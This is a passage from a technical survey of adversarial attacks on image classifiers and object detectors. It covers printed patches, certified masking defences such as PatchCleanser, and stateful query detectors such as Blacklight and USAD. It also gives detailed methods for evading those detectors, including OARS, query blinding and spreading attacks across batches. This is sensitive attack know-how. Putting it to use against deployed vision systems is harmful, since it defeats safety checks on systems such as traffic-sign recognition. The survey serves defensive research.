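Printing weakens many attacks before any defence acts. Liu, Levine and colleagues tested Segment and Complete on 138 photographs of printed patches that were made for other object detectors. The patches produced the intended false object in 11 photographs (7.97%) without a defence and in 3 (2.17%) with Segment and Complete. These counts are too small to measure the reduction precisely.

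Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at distances of up to nine metres. Average precision rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres, so the patches lost much of their effect with distance. Defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch directly. The PAD defence did worse than several simpler methods because it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image.

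Low-contrast patches can also still work after being printed. Dutta and Zhang report an average success rate of 70% for printed IAP patches across different objects and viewpoints.

Some defences make the classifier more robust instead of searching for the patch. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two paper bars covered about 19% of a speed-limit sign. At distances from 76 cm to 4.6 metres, four ordinary classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the paper's method did so in 12. The attacker had designed the bars to fool other models, so an attacker with access to the defended network might succeed more often.

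### Masking without looking for the patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids having to recognise patches by covering every place where one could be. A defender who knows the largest possible patch size needs only a modest number of masks, such as 36 in a 6 × 6 grid for a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image. Each mask measures 64 × 64 pixels, and neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart, so at least one always hides the entire patch.

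Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog "cat". In the first round, PatchCleanser runs the classifier on 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. The classifier labels 34 copies "cat" because enough of the patch is still visible. It labels one copy "dog", where the mask hides the whole patch, and happens to label another "fox", where the mask hides half of it.

PatchCleanser then checks the two minority answers by adding each of the 36 masks a second time:

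- **"Fox":** one of the second masks hides the patch, and the answer changes to "dog". Since the answers disagree, PatchCleanser discards "fox".
- **"Dog":** the first mask has already hidden the patch, and all 36 second masks still give "dog". PatchCleanser returns "dog".

If all 36 copies give the same answer in the first round, the method returns that answer straight away. If they disagree and no minority answer survives, it returns the majority answer.

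The guarantee applies to any image whose clean version the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. A mask that hides the patch makes the image identical to the clean image with the same mask, so at least one copy in the first round gets the right label. If a minority label is wrong, it fails its check, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the right label. If the majority label is wrong, the right label is in the minority and passes its check, so the defense returns it instead.

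With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations to verify (36 single masks and 630 pairs). Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, PatchCleanser with a ResNet is 81.6% accurate on clean images, and its certified accuracy is 53.0%. With a transformer, the figures are 83.9% and 62.1%. An attacker limited to one square patch of that size cannot push accuracy below the certified figure, even with full knowledge of the system.

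Classifying an image with the transformer version took 672 milliseconds. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but only 44.3% of images could then be certified. In a smaller test, 63.2% of images could be certified against a single 2% patch, but only 45.8% against two patches of 1% each.

A defender willing to reject images can certify more of them. Xiang and colleagues also tested Minority Reports, a masking method that only raises an alarm, and it certified up to 74.3% of images. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, however, it certified about as many as PatchCleanser. An attacker can also force it to reject every image, which matters for a car with no driver to take over.

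*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy with a transformer and a single round of masks. It covers every patch position with exactly six masks and, if the answers disagree, returns a class that appears exactly six times. This rule seems open to attack, because if a patch also lets a seventh masked copy give the right answer, the system returns the majority answer, which the attacker may control. The method's computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but by the paper's formula the 2% setting needs 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's 666 combinations.

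Masking also fails when one small detail decides the class. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of traffic signs with an ordinary ResNet-50, because one mask can hide the digits of a speed limit. Training the classifier on masked signs raised the certified share to 60.0%. Accuracy on signs with actual patches rose from 74.6% to 85.7%, though the attack did not target the defence.

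PatchCleanser's certificate applies to clean test images and offers no guarantee for a suspicious image encountered in use. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that an image whose patch fools the classifier never passes PatchCleanser's certification check, because the mask that hides the patch changes the prediction. MRCert can certify such an image if it finds one mask after which no three further masks change the prediction. It reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet images with a 16-pixel patch.

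### Does a patch leave the attacker less room?

A patch isn't a small change by the usual measures. A 32 × 32 patch contains 3,072 colour values, and changing each by half the brightness range gives an L2 distance of about 28, compared with about 12 for changing all 150,528 values in the image by 8/255.

A patch also restricts the attacker because the change must fit in one place. A 32 × 32 patch has 37,249 possible positions in a 224 × 224 image, and 36 masks are enough to cover them all. No similarly short list covers the ways to spread a faint perturbation over the whole image. This helps to explain why guarantees against patches are so much better. On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser with a ResNet certifies 78.8% of images against a 2.4% patch and labels 97.8% of clean images correctly. The certified detectors for spread-out perturbations reached about 42% and 43% at 8/255.

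The evidence for learned patch finders is mixed. Attackers can usually evade a detector of small perturbations with little extra distortion, but evading a patch finder can make the attack much weaker. *DisPatch* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to remove patches, tested patches optimised to fool both the object detector and the defence. When the attack put the heavier weight on evasion, the object detector still scored 0.76 out of 1 without the defence, and above 0.84 with it. But the attack added two losses with a chosen weight, a method that has often made detectors of small perturbations seem harder to evade than they are.

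IAP shows that an attacker can avoid this drawback, at least with a large patch. Larger patches also weaken the guarantees. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% for a 112 × 112 patch. IAP's patches are between these sizes, at 84 × 84. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker's patch is larger than the defender prepared for.

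## Does examining many inputs together catch more attacks?

The detectors described so far check each input separately. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can also compare the inputs it receives. This helps catch attacks because an attacker who sees only the classifier's outputs usually has to send many near-copies of one image before finding an adversarial example.

### Why attackers send near-copies

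An attacker without the network's weights can't compute a gradient by backpropagation and has to estimate it by trial. NES, a common attack of this kind, adds random noise patterns to the image, submits the results and gives more weight to the patterns that raised the loss:

gradient ≈ (1 / σn) · Σᵢ L(x + σuᵢ, y) · uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the i-th of n noise patterns and σ is the noise strength. The noise must be weak for the estimate to describe the classifier close to x, so the n queries look almost the same.

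Attackers must send even more queries when a service returns only a label, without probabilities. Most near-copies get the same label, so a single answer reveals little. The label-only version of NES estimates each probability by sending 50 more near-copies and counting the labels. With the standard four noise patterns, one gradient takes 200 queries.

### A record of each account's queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this pattern to detect an attack while it is still in progress. Their detector is "stateful" because it keeps a record of earlier queries. For each new query, it works as follows:

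1. A small CNN, the encoder, turns the image into a vector of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account and clears its record.

The encoder learns from pairs of training images. One pair consists of an image and an altered copy, for example a rotated or brightened one, with vectors e₁ and e₂. The other consists of two different images, with vectors e₃ and e₄. Training minimises

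‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

The first term pulls the vectors of near-copies together. The second pushes the vectors of different images apart until the distance between them reaches about 3.2. The threshold would flag 0.1% of the clean training images.

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues tested the label-only NES attack and the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image of the target class and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Both attacks always succeeded, but NES triggered an average of 6,377 detections and the Boundary Attack 288. That is about one detection for every 51 queries, the earliest possible, since the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, making one adversarial example takes hundreds or thousands of accounts.

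An attacker can try to hide the pattern by randomly altering each query, which Chen and colleagues call query blinding. Their most effective version used a network trained to make copies of a query that look different but keep its label. With this method, the NES attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. It triggered only 12 when the detector compared pixels instead of the CNN encoder's vectors.

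Newer attacks need far fewer accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues ran six attacks against this detector. The attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, with 2 to 21 accounts each. Some of these attackers had an easier task than Chen and colleagues' attackers, who received only labels and had to produce a chosen class. Square, which needed only two accounts, received probabilities and could produce any wrong class.

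### Blacklight's fingerprints

Closing accounts is a weak response if attackers can easily open new ones. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore keeps one record of queries from all accounts and rejects each suspicious query. It replaces the CNN with short fingerprints so that it can search this large record quickly.

Blacklight first rounds the pixel values in steps of 50, so that most small changes disappear. It slides a window along the row of values and computes a hash of each window. A hash is a number that is the same for identical windows but unrelated for windows that differ even slightly. The defender mixes in a secret random value so the attacker can't calculate the hashes. A CIFAR-10 image yields 3,053 hashes from windows of 20 values, and Blacklight keeps the 50 highest as the image's fingerprint. It rejects a query that shares more than 25 of these hashes with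 any earlier query.

In a small example, an image has eight pixel values, the window covers three, and the fingerprint keeps the four highest hashes:

- **Original:** 12, 60, 110, 118, 160, 210, 215, 48 becomes 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 0 after rounding.
- **Near-copy:** 14, 58, 111, 116, 162, 208, 213, 51 becomes 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 1.

| Window | 0,1,2 | 1,2,2 | 2,2,3 | 2,3,4 | 3,4,4 | Last window |
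|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, original | 71 | 15 | 88 | 42 | 93 | 64 |
| Hash, near-copy | 71 | 15 | 88 | 42 | 93 | 27 |

The attacker changed every pixel, but only the last value crossed a rounding boundary, so only one window's hash changed. The two fingerprints are (93, 88, 71, 64) and (93, 88, 71, 42). They share three of four hashes, so a detector that allows up to two matches would reject the near-copy.

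Li and colleagues compared Blacklight with the earlier detector on CIFAR-10. The attackers carried on after each detection, switching accounts where necessary, for up to 100,000 queries. The ECO attack doesn't estimate gradients, but HSJA, a faster relative of the Boundary Attack, does.

| Attack | Success against Chen and colleagues' detector | Queries before first detection | Success against Blacklight | Queries before first detection |
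|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with probabilities | 97% | 52 | 0% | 2 |
| NES with labels only | 85% | 52 | 0% | 2 |
| Boundary Attack | 82% | 54 | 0% | 28 |
| ECO | 78% | 53 | 0% | 2 |
| HSJA | 100% | 52 | 0% | 6 |

Much of the gap arises because the earlier detector clears its record of past queries after each detection, so it flags fewer than 2% of an attack's queries. Blacklight flagged 69% of queries in the Boundary Attack and at least 96% in the other attacks, so the attacker received few usable answers.

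The attacks' success rate was also 0% on MNIST, ImageNet and a set of traffic signs, but not all of that is due to Blacklight. On MNIST, four of the five attacks failed on most images within 100,000 queries even without a defence. CIFAR-10 is a better test because every attack usually succeeded against the undefended classifier there.

Blacklight clears its record periodically, for example once a day. An attacker could stop at every rejection and resume after the next reset, but with daily resets even the fastest attack would take about three years.

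### Attacks that learn from rejections

An attacker learns from each rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues used this information in Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), a method that can be added to existing attacks. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in use.

OARS first looks for the weakest noise that the service will accept. For NES on CIFAR-10, it searches values of σ from 0.05 to 0.5. It starts at the midpoint, 0.275, and sends 20 queries. If the service rejects any of them, OARS tries about 0.39 next, and if the service accepts them all, it tries about 0.16. After ten such steps, OARS has a value just large enough to avoid most rejections. During the attack, it replaces each rejected query with a new random one. It adjusts the size of the attack's steps in the same way.

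The table gives success rates against Blacklight with OARS, followed by the average number of queries in successful attacks. Without OARS, all six attacks had a success rate of 0% on both datasets. NES and Square receive probabilities, and the other four receive only labels. NES, HSJA and QEBA (a variant of HSJA) aim for a chosen wrong class.

| Attack with OARS | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
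| NES | 99% / 1,540 | 100% / 10,551 |
| Square | 93% / 218 | 84% / 173 |
| HSJA | 82% / 1,615 | 50% / 27,620 |
| QEBA | 98% / 1,294 | 50% / 37,924 |
| SurFree | 81% / 145 | 93% / 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack | 98% / 3,302 | 38% / 4,262 |

Blacklight still makes attacks slightly more expensive. NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and about 600 more against Blacklight, which add less than a dollar at typical prices. The largest extra cost was about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet.

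Stricter settings didn't stop OARS. When Feng and colleagues set Blacklight to also reject queries that were less alike, its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. OARS adapted by moving its queries further apart. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate of such systems and treats the conflict between detecting attacks and avoiding false positives as fundamental.

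A service could also hide its rejections by returning random labels. But then anyone who submitted the same unaltered photograph twice might get a wrong label, which is the kind of error the attacker was trying to cause.

### Adding the history of the classifier's answers

Blacklight also rejects harmless queries that are near-copies of each other, such as consecutive frames from a security camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, distinguish these from attacks using the classifier's probabilities, or soft labels. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the probability of the original class tends to drift, for example from 0.95 to 0.91, 0.86 and 0.80. On camera frames, it should go up and down without a pattern.

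Their detector first groups similar queries, using fingerprints like Blacklight's but with coarser and partly random rounding. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector applies the Ljung-Box test, a standard test of whether successive values in a series are related. It raises an alarm only if the test finds that they are.

Lee and colleagues tested 100 sequences of each kind, with 50 queries per sequence. The table gives the number flagged on CIFAR-10, then on ImageNet. The tuned version of Blacklight uses settings chosen for the highest overall accuracy.

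| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated images | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One image with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Camera frames | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

This is a large improvement for any service that receives video. The response is slower, however, because the two-phase detector took an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet to identify an attack.

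The evidence that the new detector stops OARS is weaker. On ImageNet, using OARS, HSJA succeeded against Blacklight 35% of the time and the Boundary Attack succeeded 55% of the time, while neither succeeded against the first phase of the new detector within 50,000 queries. To get past that phase, OARS needed roughly twice as much noise as against Blacklight. Lee and colleagues also write that OARS still produces adversarial examples, but with so much noise that they defeat the purpose of the attack. This is consistent with the reported 0% success rate only if such noisy images weren't counted as successes.

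Their version of OARS also seems to have been weak. On CIFAR-10 it never succeeded against Blacklight, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% for HSJA and 98% for the Boundary Attack. The zeros for the new detector may therefore partly reflect a poor attack. The test also used only 20 images per dataset and left out the second phase. The detector raises an alarm only if both phases find something, so an attacker could leave the queries similar and try to disguise the drift in the probabilities instead.

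### Attacks that leave no sequence

Recording queries doesn't help against an attack transferred from a substitute network, because the attacker submits only the finished image. Chen and colleagues used the C&W attack to make adversarial images on one CIFAR-10 network, then tested them on another. The images fooled the second network 59% of the time when any wrong class counted as success, and 19% of the time when it had to be the class the attacker chose.

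They suggest combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made on several other networks. This reduced the two figures to 16% and 1% but raised the classifier's error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%, so the untargeted transferred images did little more harm than clean ones.

An attacker who doesn't care which image the classifier gets wrong can submit unrelated photographs, because a classifier with 92% accuracy mislabels about one in 13.

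### Testing a whole batch

A batch test compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean images to check whether both could come from the same source. It can detect transferred attacks because it looks for unusual images, not similar ones. Carlini and Wagner found that an early test of this kind couldn't detect their attack. Zhou, Tian and colleagues argue in *USAD* (2026) that such tests mostly compare averages, while attacks also change the spread of the classifier's features and their response to noise.

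USAD therefore combines two measurements. The first is the spread of the final-layer features:

V = 1 − average similarity between two different images in the set

If the average similarity is 0.60 in the reference set and 0.75 in the batch, V is 0.40 for the reference set and 0.25 for the batch, and the squared difference is 0.0225. For the second measurement, USAD adds random noise to each image 200 times, records how the image's features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two sets.

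USAD decides whether a difference is large enough for an alarm by pooling all the images, then repeatedly splitting them at random into two new sets and measuring the difference between those sets. It raises an alarm if the real difference exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. A batch of clean images from the same source as the reference set will then cause a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the classifier. Clean images from a slightly different source cause more false alarms. On a newer collection of CIFAR-10-style photographs, the two measurements used separately gave false alarms for 8% and 10% of batches.

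The power of a test is the share of attacked batches that it flags. On CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 4/255, the USAD test had a power of 1.000 with ten images, all of them attacked, compared with 0.752 for the best earlier test. When the attacker also minimised USAD's score, the test's power fell to 0.818 with ten images but was 0.998 with 20. A larger batch gives the test more evidence and requires the attacker to make more images look normal.

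A different adaptive attack did much better. Zhou and colleagues added a term for evading USAD to the C&W attack, and USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches, even when each contained 50 attacked images. The attack used fixed weights for its separate aims, so one that balanced them better might evade USAD even more often.

USAD also weakens when clean images dilute the attack. The next results are for batches of 50 and an attacker who ignores USAD:

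| Clean images in the batch | 0% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches flagged | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% | 4% |

Larger batches help, but slowly. According to Zhou and colleagues, halving the share of attacked images requires about four times as much data for the same power. The amount of data here is an effective sample size,

N = nm / (n + m)

where n is the size of the reference set and m the size of the batch. With 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises N only from 33 to 91, and it can never exceed 100. In a test with ε = 8/255, this increase raised USAD's power from 0.65 to 0.96 when 10% of the images were attacked. When 1% were attacked, its power was still only 0.067 with 1,000 images, barely above the false-alarm rate.

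An attacker can therefore hide by spreading the attacks out. If 100 attacks are scattered among 100,000 inputs, a batch of 50 will usually contain none and rarely more than one. With one attacked image in 50, USAD raised an alarm 5% of the time, which is no higher than its permitted false-alarm rate on clean batches. Over 2,000 batches, that would give about 100 alarms, which would be almost useless for detecting the attacks. If the same 100 attacks arrived one after another, they would be concentrated in two or three batches, and USAD would very probably flag at least one of those batches.

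Even a correct alarm doesn't show which images in the batch were tampered with. If five images in a batch of 50 are adversarial, rejecting the whole batch also rejects 45 clean ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the images by how much each contributes to the score, or passing the batch to a detector that judges images one at a time, but their guarantee on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole. A detector that judges single images also brings back the problem of adaptive attacks. When they tested PFD, a recent detector of this kind, with the same adapted C&W method, it caught none of the images made to evade it.
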